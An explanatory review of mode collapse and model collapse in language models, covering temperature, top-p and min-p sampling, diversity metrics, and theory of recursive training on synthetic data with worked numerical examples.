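# Mode collapse in language models trained on their own outputs, and whether sampling settings can remedy it

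## Mode collapse, model collapse and the settings that control sampling

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many requests have more than one good answer, such as a request for a character's name, a news topic or a solution to a programming problem. Mode collapse is the tendency to give nearly the same answer to such a request every time, so that the model's answers vary less than those found in the population or text it should represent. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) recounts that reports of this began soon after developers introduced instruction tuning in 2022. People often try to fix it by changing the sampling settings, chiefly temperature and top-p, which control how random each choice of word is. Whether that helps depends on what caused the loss of variety and on what the settings change.

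### How a model draws a token

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, called the context, the network computes one score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1. With z(i) for the logit of token i and T for the temperature, it reads:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

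The sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's own probabilities. The software draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities from the formula, adds it to the context and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end of the text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

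To draw a token, the computer in effect cuts a line of length 1 into segments, one per token, each as long as that token's probability. It then generates a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose segment contains that number. The random seed is the starting value for the random number generator. Repeating a request with the same seed and settings normally reproduces the answer. A new seed gives a new draw from the same probabilities, so it doesn't make rare answers more likely.

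Temperature changes the probabilities by dividing the logits by T, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. A temperature below 1 increases the relative differences between token probabilities, and as T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. A temperature above 1 reduces these differences but doesn't change the order of the tokens.

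*On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out that softmax never returns exactly zero, so every token keeps some probability, however absurd it would be in context. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) called these tokens the "unreliable tail". There are tens of thousands of them, and although each is improbable, together they come up too often. When the researchers sampled from the full probability distribution of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the text drifted into gibberish. Searching for the most probable text instead produced endless repetition.

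Several rules cut off this tail before the draw:

- **Top-k** keeps the k likeliest tokens and rescales their probabilities. One fixed k suits few contexts, because sometimes hundreds of continuations are reasonable and sometimes only one is.
- **Top-p**, or nucleus sampling, is the rule that Holtzman and colleagues proposed in response. It keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p, so the number of candidates grows and shrinks with the context.
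- **Min-p** comes from Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*. It multiplies the likeliest token's probability by a chosen fraction and drops every token that falls below the result. With a fraction of 0.1, a top token at 0.90 sets the bar at 0.09, and a top token at 0.20 sets it at 0.02.

Suppose a model had only four possible next tokens after "for dessert she picked a ripe", with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05.

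| Setting | pear | plum | fig | quince |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.7 | 0.589 | 0.284 | 0.105 | 0.022 |
| T = 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| T = 1.5 | 0.421 | 0.300 | 0.189 | 0.091 |
| T = 1, top-p 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.316 | 0.158 | 0 |

At T = 1, pear is ten times as likely as quince. The ratio rises to about 27 at T = 0.7 and falls to 4.6 at T = 1.5. At T = 1, top-p 0.9 keeps pear, plum and fig, because pear and plum sum to only 0.80 and fig brings the total to 0.95. Quince is removed. Top-p 0.9 also removes quince if the temperature is first raised to 1.5, because the first three fruits still sum to 0.909. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1, applied after temperature as Nguyen and colleagues do, would keep quince at T = 1.5, where the threshold is 0.042, and remove it at T = 0.7, where the threshold is 0.059.

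Min-p is meant for high temperatures. In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, an unfinished sentence about rainbows ends with "dispersion of", and the probability that the next word is "light" falls from 98.3 per cent at T = 1 to 34.4 per cent at T = 3. At T = 3, top-p keeps "water" and "moisture" among the candidates, while min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight".

### From base model to assistant

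A base model has learned only to predict text, usually from a very large collection of documents. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. This usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate example answers by adjusting its weights (the network's internal numbers) to make each token of those answers more probable.

In preference training, people or other models compare answers to the same prompt, and the model learns to produce the preferred kind more often. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, each answer gets a numerical reward, and training raises the probability of high-reward answers. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from a network that predicts human preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the version based on human preferences.

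Preference training normally includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, give the result that such training would reach if it worked perfectly:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the better-rewarded answer ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.1. An answer that the starting model gave half the time can therefore almost disappear because raters liked it somewhat less, even if it isn't wrong.

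Requests to the assistant also come in a fixed chat template, a set of role markers and special tokens that surround the user's message and show where the reply begins. Post-training examples usually use the same template, so the model learns to associate those markers with the assistant's way of answering.

### Two kinds of collapse

The term "mode collapse" comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network turns random numbers into images and another tries to tell them from real ones. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) warned of a "Helvetica scenario", in which the generator maps too many different inputs to the same output. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) reports that complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common, and gives the example of a partly collapsed generator that produces different views of the same dog.

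Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) described the first well-known case in language models, in text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions. Its original title attributed the collapse to RLHF, but a correction later reported evidence from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found more collapse in text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained by supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples, than in RLHF models.

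The follow-up defined mode collapse as a large rise in the model's confidence and a fall in the entropy, or spread, of its outputs. That definition is too broad, because a model asked for the capital of France should be confident and give the same answer each time. Skobelev and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the model's answers with those of a target population under the same prompt, which also accounts for answers that vary more than the population's. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) compare the model's outputs with its training data instead. Their example is a model that writes only positive reviews of books that received mixed reviews from human readers. They add that less variety is sometimes better, as when a model writes efficient code more often.

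Model collapse is different from mode collapse. It occurs in a training loop where a model writes text, a model learns from that text, and the steps repeat. Each round is called a generation. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process across generations. In the early form, models lose information about the tails of the original data, meaning its rare content. In the late form, they converge on something that bears little resemblance to the original data, often with much less variety.

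Even "model collapse" has no settled meaning. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions. Some concern a model's error on real data, which may rise slightly, rise catastrophically or grow without limit. Others concern shrinking variance, the loss of rare data, or the appearance of content that the real data never contained. Another, the disappearance or blurring of whole clusters of the data, is sometimes also called "mode collapse". These differences have led researchers to opposite conclusions from the same result. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this model collapse because the error had risen, while another team took the same graph as evidence that collapse had not happened, because the error stopped rising.

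Mode collapse describes one model at one moment, while model collapse describes a sequence of models. Mode collapse can appear even in a model that was never trained on machine-written text. Model collapse often includes a loss of variety, but a later generation can also get worse by making new errors.

### Where narrowing starts and where sampling settings enter

Training a model on its own outputs can narrow its range of answers, because any finite sample of text misses some rare answers and the next generation learns from that sample. Post-training narrows the range by shifting probability towards the answers that examples or raters favour. Prompt format narrows it without changing the weights, because the template is part of the context and a different context produces different logits. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) isolates this effect by giving the same model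 the same task with and without its template. All three effects may be present in one assistant.

When a model answers a user, sampling settings affect only that answer, because they leave the model's weights unchanged. When a model writes training data, the settings also affect what the next model learns. Low temperature and a very small top-p or top-k remove rare events from the generated text, as *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes. In the fruit example, a model that writes its data under top-p 0.9 never mentions a quince. A successor trained only on that data has no examples that would raise the word's probability above a trace, whatever temperature its users choose later.

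Whether sampling settings can remedy collapse therefore has to be judged separately for each place they are used. A setting that makes one reply more varied may not help the next generation of models. Keeping rare content in a training set may also let in errors that the next model will learn.

### Measuring diversity

To detect mode collapse, researchers need either the model's probabilities or many answers to the same prompt, because no single answer can reveal it. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes how, during reinforcement learning, the reward can rise and every answer can score well while the range of answers shrinks.

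**Entropy**, −Σ p(i) log p(i), measures how evenly probability is spread. It is 0 when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. With logarithms to base 2, the fruit distribution has an entropy of 1.65 bits at T = 1 and 1.81 bits at T = 1.5. Its entropy is 1.43 bits both at T = 0.7 and under top-p 0.9, although quince keeps some probability at T = 0.7 and has none under top-p. Entropy over tokens also ignores meaning, since different words can begin the same answer, so Yun and colleagues also label each answer by topic and compute the entropy of the labels. The result depends on the labels used. If every football story is labelled "sport", for example, the score does not reflect that all of them concern the same match.

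**Unique n-grams** and **self-BLEU** compare wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens or words. The distinct-n score divides the number of different n-grams in a set of answers by the total number, so a higher score means more variety. Because long answers repeat phrases more often, *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) adds a version that corrects for length. Self-BLEU uses BLEU, an n-gram overlap score from machine translation, to compare each answer with the others, so a lower score means more variety. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) uses self-BLEU to compare human and model texts, with model samples the same size as the human sets.

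Neither score captures differences in content. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) asked crowdworkers to answer questions such as what someone had missed in the first 20 minutes. Some wrote sets of replies that differed in substance, and others wrote variations on "not much". Human judges could easily tell the two kinds of set apart, but distinct-n could not. The same n-gram scores tracked temperature well, so Tevet and Berant concluded that settings like temperature mostly change the form of a text. A rise in distinct-n at a higher temperature is therefore weak evidence that a model is producing new content.

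Worse, incoherent text scores as diverse. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) reports that randomly shuffling the words in GPT-4-turbo's sentences raised their score from 79.5 to 96.8 out of 100 on a version of self-BLEU reversed so that higher means more diverse. The paper also tested how often each measure agreed with a GPT-4o judge on which of two sets was more diverse. For the GPT-4-turbo sets, self-BLEU agreed 48.4 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance, and the best measure based on meaning agreed 80.7 per cent of the time. However, the judge itself matched human annotators in only 80.6 per cent of cases, and on another task the two kinds of measure performed almost equally well.

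**Embedding distance** is the usual way to compare meaning. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, placing texts with similar meanings close together. The distance between two answers is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, and the score is the average distance over all pairs. This score handles paraphrase better, but nonsense can still inflate it. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, grammatical but meaningless sentences raised one such score from 26.8 to 42.0. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) objects that the numbers in an embedding have no plain interpretation and that researchers must choose among a vast number of embedding models. Scores from different embedding models are not comparable.

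**Collision probability** is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide, or Σ p(i)². Its reciprocal is the effective number of choices, which equals K when K answers are equally likely. For the fruit distribution at T = 1, the collision probability is 0.365 and the effective number is 2.7. The effective number falls to 2.3 at T = 0.7 and rises to 3.2 at T = 1.5. Skobelev and colleagues divide the model's collision probability by the target's, so a ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices as the people it stands in for. They replace exact coincidence with a similarity score between 0 and 1 for texts such as long essays, which almost never match word for word, and the weaknesses of that score carry over to the result.

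Squaring the probabilities also makes this measure barely sensitive to the loss of rare answers, which is what early model collapse means. If one answer has a probability of 50 per cent and fifty others have 1 per cent each, the effective number of choices is 3.92. If twenty-five of the rare answers vanish and the remaining twenty-five double in probability, it drops only to 3.85.

None of these measures accounts for the quality of the answers. Validity, the share of the model's probability that falls on acceptable answers, has to be measured separately. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) combines diversity and validity by counting only answers that are both valid and different in meaning, then dividing by the number of answers generated. The method works best where validity can be tested, as with a computer program that must produce the right output. For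 a poem, someone has to decide what counts as acceptable, and a strict judge may reject unusual poems along with bad ones.

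## Theory: how a training loop makes chance errors permanent

### A model that only counts

In the simplest training loop, the model counts how often each item appears in n examples, gives each item a probability equal to its share, and draws n new examples from these probabilities. The next model does the same with the new examples, and the loop repeats. Such a model has unlimited capacity and no built-in bias toward any item, so any errors come from chance alone.

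Suppose a rare first name in a list of fictional characters has probability p. One draw misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. If p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that probability is about 37 per cent, even though the name should appear once on average. A name that doesn't appear gets a count of zero and therefore a probability of zero, so no later model can draw it. Names that survive with one or two copies can be lost the same way in the next round. About 53 per cent of names that start at 1 in 1,000 have vanished after two generations, and about 84 per cent after ten.

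Riis (2026) proves in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* that an item's expected share in the next generation equals its present share, so the process is not biased against rare names. In the example, a name that survives the first round has 1.6 copies on average, which makes up for the names that vanish. Random variation around the average builds up over the generations. Population geneticists call this process Wright–Fisher drift, in which gene variants in a finite population spread or die out by chance.

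The process stops when one item fills the whole sample, because the model can then write nothing else. Shumailov and colleagues show that this must eventually happen if the sample size n stays fixed, and that an item's chance of being the one left equals its original probability. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) proves that the expected number of generations before total collapse is at least of order n and at most of order n², and its simulations suggest that order n is closer. With 1,000 examples per generation, rare names begin to disappear at once, but total collapse takes roughly a thousand generations or more.

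### How fast variety falls

The collision probability C, the sum of the squared probabilities, gives the pace of the loss. Skobelev and colleagues derive its expected rise after one refit. An item's estimated share has mean p(i) and variance p(i)(1 − p(i))/n. The average of a square equals the squared mean plus the variance, so the squared share averages p(i)² + p(i)(1 − p(i))/n. Summing over all items gives:

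expected new C = C + (1 − C)/n

The same result follows from tracing answers back to their source. Two answers drawn from the refitted model come from the same training example with probability 1/n, and then they must coincide. Otherwise they come from two different examples, which coincide with probability C. The total, 1/n + (1 − 1/n)C, is the expression above in another form. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that two answers differ:

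expected new (1 − C) = (1 − 1/n) × (1 − C)

The chance that two draws differ is therefore multiplied, on average, by (1 − 1/n) in each generation, and by (1 − 1/n)^t over t generations. The table starts from 100 equally likely names, and its effective numbers are the reciprocals of the average C.

| Generations | Average C, n = 1,000 | Effective number, n = 1,000 | Effective number, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
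| 0 | 0.010 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.011 | 91 | 99 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 50 | 91 |
| 100 | 0.104 | 9.6 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.636 | 1.6 | 9.6 |

With ten times as many examples per generation, the loop takes roughly ten times as many generations to collapse. If the number of examples doubles every generation, starting from 1,000, the losses shrink so quickly that about 83 effective names remain however long the loop runs. Adding a constant 1,000 examples per generation delays the collapse enormously but does not prevent it. *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis by Ott (2025), reaches a similar condition for two other simple models, linear regression and the fitting of bell curves. In both, collapse occurs with probability 1 unless the data grow fast enough or the loop keeps its old data.

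The n in these formulas is the number of examples that bear on one context, which can be tiny even in a huge training set. Small rises in collision probability can also compound over a long answer. Skobelev and colleagues illustrate this with an answer made of 50 successive choices, each with 100 equally likely options and 1,000 training examples. One refit raises the collision probability of each choice by 9.9 per cent, so the chance that two whole answers match rises about 112-fold. The calculation assumes that every branch behaves identically, which is not true of real text.

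### What a neural network changes

A neural network keeps no separate tally for each context. It uses the same weights everywhere, so examples from one context change its predictions in others. Skobelev and colleagues point out that the (1 − C)/n formula therefore doesn't carry over to transformers, the networks behind most language models, and that no adjusted value of n restores it. Their general formula for the gap between a fitted model's expected C and the target's C has three parts:

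gap = variance between fits + Σ b(i)² + 2 Σ p(i) b(i)

Here p(i) is the true probability of item i, and b(i) is the average error in the model's estimate of it. The counting model has no average error, so only the variance remains, and C can only rise on average. A network can have average errors, which may make the last part of the formula negative. For example, a network that starts with nearly equal probabilities and gets too little training will underestimate the probabilities of common items, and its answers will vary too much. Skobelev and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial languages with known probabilities and found errors in both directions.

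Softmax also never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so a lost item can in principle return. In practice, an item with a probability of one in a billion would rarely appear in a million draws. A word can also survive while the distinctive phrases around it disappear. Riis describes this in models that fall back on a shorter context when they have no data for a longer one. Their text stays fluent but becomes more generic. In Riis's demonstration using Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, a model that predicts each token from the two before it lost rare contexts over ten generations of 120,000 tokens each and fell back on shorter ones.

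Shumailov and colleagues name three sources of error in a training loop. The main one is statistical approximation error, which arises because samples are finite and disappears as the sample size approaches infinity. The counting model isolates this error.

Functional expressivity error comes from a model class too limited to represent the data. If the data form two separate clusters and the model can represent only a single bell curve, the fit will be wrong even with unlimited data. The curve's peak may fall in the empty space between the clusters, so the model can produce outputs that never occurred in the original data. Without the other two kinds of error, this error occurs only once, because the next model can copy a single bell curve perfectly.

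Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, such as the choice of objective or a bias in gradient descent, the method that adjusts the weights step by step. It would remain even with infinite data and a perfectly flexible model. The three errors can reinforce or offset one another. For example, a more flexible model may correct for noise or copy it more faithfully.

Shumailov and colleagues also prove a result for bell curves, where each generation estimates the mean and variance from a fixed number of samples drawn from the previous curve. The variance shrinks to zero with probability 1, even though each estimate of it is correct on average. This happens because the errors multiply. For example, a variance that rises by half and then falls by half ends at 75 per cent of its starting value. The mean also drifts, and nothing returns it to its original value, so the expected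 squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

### Drift towards the learner's preferences

Chance explains only part of the outcome if learners have biases. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) compares trained networks with pure Wright–Fisher drift and finds that they behave like drift plus a measurable bias in a particular direction. Research on human language evolution offers a theory of where such a bias leads. In iterated learning, each learner learns a language from the previous learner's examples, then produces examples for the next.

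*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses a chain of learners that follow Bayes' rule, each learning from examples produced by the one before. All learners start with the same prior, which is the probability they assign to each possible language before seeing any examples. Each learner updates these probabilities using the examples, then picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities. The paper proves that, as the chain grows, the probability that a learner speaks a given language approaches that language's prior probability, whatever language the first learner spoke.

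Suppose that one learner's language h is distributed according to the prior P(h). Its examples d then have probability P(d) = Σ P(d|h)P(h), summed over languages. The next learner picks h with probability Σ P(h|d)P(d), summed over possible examples. By the rules of probability this equals P(h), so the next learner's language has the same distribution. Standard results on chains of random steps show that other starting distributions also converge to the prior, provided the chain can move between all the languages. After the first learner, the original examples are no longer used, but the prior still affects every step.

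In one of their examples, two languages agree on how to label half of all objects, each learner sees a single labelled object, and speakers mislabel objects 5 per cent of the time. The first language has a prior probability of 60 per cent. If a chain starts with a speaker of the second language, the calculated probability of the first language is 36 per cent after one learner and 59 per cent after five.

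If learners instead always choose the most probable language, the long-run chance of the first language in the same example rises to 95 per cent, for any prior between 50 and 95 per cent. A slight initial preference for a language can therefore lead nearly all learners to adopt it. This case may be closer to machine learning, because training a network normally produces one best-fitting set of weights, and Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent can amount to choosing the most probable hypothesis.

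*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) credits Ren and colleagues with applying the theory to language models in 2024. They proved that repeated self-training steadily amplifies a model's prior biases if its learning from examples in the prompt approximates Bayesian inference. That condition is demanding because neural networks are still far from ideal Bayesian learners, as noted in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024), which relies on the same convergence result.

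The counting model falls outside Griffiths and Kalish's theorem, because the chain can never leave a state in which only one item survives. They call such states sinks and point out that the outcome then depends on where the chain began. A small prior preference for variety removes the sinks. *Neutral evolution* (2011) describes how Reali and Griffiths linked drift and Bayesian learning through the Dirichlet distribution, a standard prior for proportions that in effect adds a small constant to every count. With 100 names and 1,000 examples, adding 0.1 to each count gives a vanished name about a 9 per cent chance of reappearing in the next generation.

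The two accounts make different predictions about repeated runs of a loop from the same data. Under pure chance, the runs end with different surviving items, but their average still matches the original data. Under iterated learning, the runs drift in the same direction and lose their dependence on the starting data. Larger samples slow chance losses in proportion to their size, but for learners that choose at random in proportion to probability, they change only the speed of the drift towards the prior. A learner's bias can also displace an item that was common at the start, which chance rarely does early on.

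Guo and colleagues propose a sharper test based on compositionality, the systematic link between a sentence's form and its meaning. They predict that compositionality first rises, as irregular forms drop out, and then falls, because nothing in the loop rewards successful communication. Ordinary model collapse, they argue, would cause only a decline. They found the rise and fall in two language models, including in runs that started from highly regular text. This is evidence for a bias somewhere in the loop, but the bias may come from sampling rather than the learner, because their default settings (temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.95) also favour common forms.

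They also trained every generation from the same base model, which satisfies the theorem's assumption of an unchanging prior. A loop in which each model continues from its predecessor's weights breaks that assumption. Drift towards a preference does not always ruin the data. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that chains of simple networks can settle on well-structured data.

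### How much real data is enough

The proofs of inevitable collapse in Shumailov and colleagues assume that no original data re-enter the loop. Fresh real examples give lost items a way back. Suppose that a share r of the n examples in every generation of the counting loop comes from the original population, whose collision probability is C₀. Two different examples are both synthetic (written by the model) with probability (1 − r)². In every other case at least one is real, and the chance that they coincide averages C₀. The average C then settles at:

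C = [1/n + (1 − 1/n)(1 − (1 − r)²)C₀] / [1 − (1 − 1/n)(1 − r)²]

For 100 equally likely names, this gives the following long-run effective numbers:

| Real share in each generation | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 17 | 95 |
| 10% | 66 | 99.5 |
| 50% | 88 | 99.9 |
| 100% | 91 | 99.9 |

Any positive share of real examples prevents total collapse, but how much variety survives depends on their number as well as their share. If one per cent of 1,000 names are real, each generation gets ten real names, too few to keep a hundred different names in the data.

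Results for bell curves are similarly encouraging. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) studies repeated estimation of a mean and covariance from real and synthetic data that the learner doesn't distinguish. The estimates converge to the true values for any fixed share of real data above zero, and even for a share that shrinks towards zero slowly enough. However, the mean converges more slowly as the share falls, so a small share may be of little use within a realistic number of generations. Bell curves are also easier to recover than language. The mean and covariance determine a bell curve's tails, so the tails recover once those estimates do, whereas each rare name or fact in a language has to reappear separately.

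Earlier guarantees required stronger conditions. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) summarises one that requires an accurate first model and a high proportion of clean data at every step. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) addresses a more practical question by forecasting the chance that coverage of rare content falls below a set level within a limited number of rounds, given fixed quotas of fresh real data and the previous model's outputs. The forecast allows for coverage to recover later, which is impossible in the counting model without real data.

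Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They study linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from d input features. The real numbers follow one rule and the synthetic numbers a slightly different one, with a mean squared difference of c². If a fraction f of the n training examples is synthetic and the noise has variance σ², the error on real data is approximately:

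error ≈ σ²d/n + f²c²

More data shrink the first term but not the second, so the error never falls below f²c². Giving the synthetic examples less weight doesn't help unless the weight goes to zero. Dohmatob and colleagues therefore conclude that even 1 per cent of synthetic data can make larger training sets useless. The formula supports this, but the floor may be very low. With σ² and c² both 1 and f = 0.01, the floor is 0.0001, and the first term doesn't fall to that level until there are 10,000 examples per feature. At f = 0.5, the floor is 0.25.

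The result also assumes that c² stays fixed as the amount of data grows. This is reasonable for a generator with a lasting defect, such as a sampling rule that always cuts off rare words, but not for one that improves with more real data. The appendix of *Strong Model Collapse* implies a mismatch of about σ²d/n for a generator that learned from n real examples, so the error floor falls as n grows. "Collapse" in this theorem means that the error stops improving, not that the output loses variety. This is one of the competing definitions that Schaeffer and colleagues catalogued. For language models, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that one round of large-scale training on partly synthetic text doesn't necessarily worsen performance, though the kind of synthetic text matters.

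When Dohmatob and colleagues let the generator improve over repeated rounds with a constant real share, the floor disappears. The error approaches σ²d/n divided by (1 − f²), which is 1.33 times the error from an all-real training set of the same size when f = 0.5, and 5.3 times when f = 0.9. In their simulations with f = 0.5, however, the loop did worse than training on the real half alone, even though the formula implies that the real half alone would give twice the all-real error. This may be because the simulations reused the same real examples in each round, whereas the formula assumes that the synthetic data's errors are independent of the real sample. If the real share shrinks towards zero, the error grows with every round.

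Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, look for a ratio μ of human to synthetic examples that guarantees stability. In their model the dataset keeps growing, so chance fluctuations fade and a smooth equation describes the learned probabilities θ:

rate of change of θ = [τ(θ) − θ] + μ(θ₀ − θ) + training error

Here θ₀ is the human distribution and τ(θ) is the model's distribution after the temperature setting. The ratio of human to synthetic examples that their theorem requires rises steeply as the rarest outcome becomes rarer. For 100 equally likely outcomes at T = 1, it requires more than 20,000 human examples for every synthetic one. To make the remaining error shrink in proportion to the number of outcomes, they suggest a ratio that grows slightly faster than that number to the power 2.5. The figures are this high partly because they use a strict measure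 of distance, under which two distributions with no outcomes in common stay far apart however many outcomes there are.

The theorem shows only that these amounts are sufficient, although Marchi and colleagues describe their result as a minimum. At T = 1, temperature leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the first bracket is zero. With perfect training, θ then returns to the human distribution for any μ above zero. When T is below 1, the bracket shifts probability towards the most likely outcomes in every round, and the human data have to offset that shift.

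## Theory: what temperature and top-p can and cannot change

Temperature can spread a model's probability more evenly, but it applies the same rule to every outcome, good or bad. Skobelev and colleagues work out what follows from this. Let q(a) and q(b) be the probabilities of two outcomes at T = 1. Temperature raises each to the power 1/T and divides both by the same total, which cancels from their ratio:

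q_T(a) / q_T(b) = (q(a) / q(b))^(1/T)

Taking logarithms gives:

log [q_T(a) / q_T(b)] = (1/T) × log [q(a) / q(b)]

The left side is the log-odds of a against b. Dividing by a positive T does not change a number's sign, so temperature never changes which of two outcomes is more likely. An outcome with a probability of zero also stays at zero, so temperature cannot make new outcomes possible.

### Matching the amount of variety but not the answers

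Skobelev and colleagues illustrate the limit with a model and a target population that rank six outcomes differently. The row for T = 1.5 and the effective numbers of choices follow from the formulas above.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, T = 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 3.0 |
| Model, T = 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 4.0 |
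| Target | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 4.0 |

At a temperature of about 1.5, the model has the same effective number of choices as the target, so comparing only their collision probabilities would not reveal a difference. But outcome F has a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.30, and B has almost five times its target probability. Matching the target would still require moving 43 per cent of the probability to other outcomes, compared with 49 per cent at T = 1. Even at an infinite temperature, which makes all six outcomes equally likely, 35 per cent would still have to move.

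Skobelev and colleagues prove that adjusting the temperature can produce any effective number of outcomes between the number tied for most probable (usually one) and the number with non-zero probability. Temperature can therefore easily match a target's variety, but it can match the target's probabilities only in the very special case where the target is the model's own distribution raised to some power.

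Softmax gives almost every answer a nonzero probability, but a sufficiently rare answer is unlikely to appear in any realistic number of replies. A higher temperature can make rare good answers more likely, but it does the same for equally rare bad ones.

Sima, Papagiannis and colleagues (2026), in *All Repetition and No Creativity Makes GenAI a Dull Boy*, look for the sampling rule with the highest entropy whose text stays, on average, above a chosen level of probability under the model. If all the next-token distributions are known in advance, the best rule is ordinary temperature sampling, which raises each distribution to the same power. This result supports using temperature where the model's probability is a good guide to quality, but elsewhere the extra entropy may come from nonsense.

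### Top-p can only narrow a single step

Top-p sets the probabilities of the least likely tokens to zero and scales up the rest by the same factor, leaving their ratios unchanged. This concentrates the distribution, so its entropy cannot rise and top-p never adds variety to the draw of a single token. It can help indirectly, by removing enough of the tail to make a higher temperature usable. In the six-outcome example, top-p 0.9 at T = 1 removes E and F, which make up 55 per cent of the target. At T = 1.5 it still removes F.

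Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, measured this loss on text written by people by checking whether truncation would have kept each actual next token. Averaged over five open models, top-p 0.9 removed about 8 per cent of the tokens, and top-k with k = 10 removed about 18 per cent. If those losses were independent, a 50-token passage would have a 1.5 per cent chance of keeping every token under top-p 0.9, though in real text the losses can cluster.

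Top-p 0.9 removed 8 per cent of the writers' tokens, which is close to the share of probability it discards, so the figure is not evidence of a fault in the models. The choice of rule still matters, because a rule that drops every token below a fixed probability removed 4.2 per cent of the writers' tokens while keeping about as many candidates on average.

Turning off top-p does not restore all the diversity of the training text. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) compared short continuations written by open models with those in the models' training text. On its entropy-based measure, OLMo's training text had an effective 339 distinguishable continuations, while the model had 287 with top-p and 297 when it sampled from its full distribution. Most of the gap was therefore already present in the model's own probabilities.

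### Whole answers and single tokens

The proof of order preservation applies to any fixed list of outcomes, including a list of complete answers. Real samplers, however, apply temperature to one token at a time. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* calls these two procedures global and local annealing. Global annealing would raise the probability p(y) of each whole answer y to the power 1/T and divide by one total for all answers. Nobody can compute that total exactly, because it covers every text the model could write. Local annealing rescales at every step, and *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the result:

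probability of y = p(y)^(1/T) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … )

Each Z is the total for one step and depends on the text so far. The two procedures agree only if the product of these totals is the same for every answer. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) calls it a common misconception that the two procedures are equivalent.

The difference can reverse the order of complete replies. Suppose a reply stops after its first sentence with probability 0.30 and otherwise continues to one of two equally likely endings. The short reply is then the least likely of the three, at 0.30 against 0.35 for each longer one. At T = 2, the probability of the short reply rises to 0.40 and that of each longer reply falls to 0.30, so the short reply becomes the most likely.

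A higher temperature can reduce variety. In an example from Skobelev and colleagues, a reply stops with probability 0.4 or continues to one of 100 equally likely endings. As the temperature rises, the chance of stopping approaches 0.5, and the effective number of replies falls from 6.1 towards 4.0. Raising the temperature never lowers that number under global annealing, which rescales the probabilities of whole replies rather than individual tokens.

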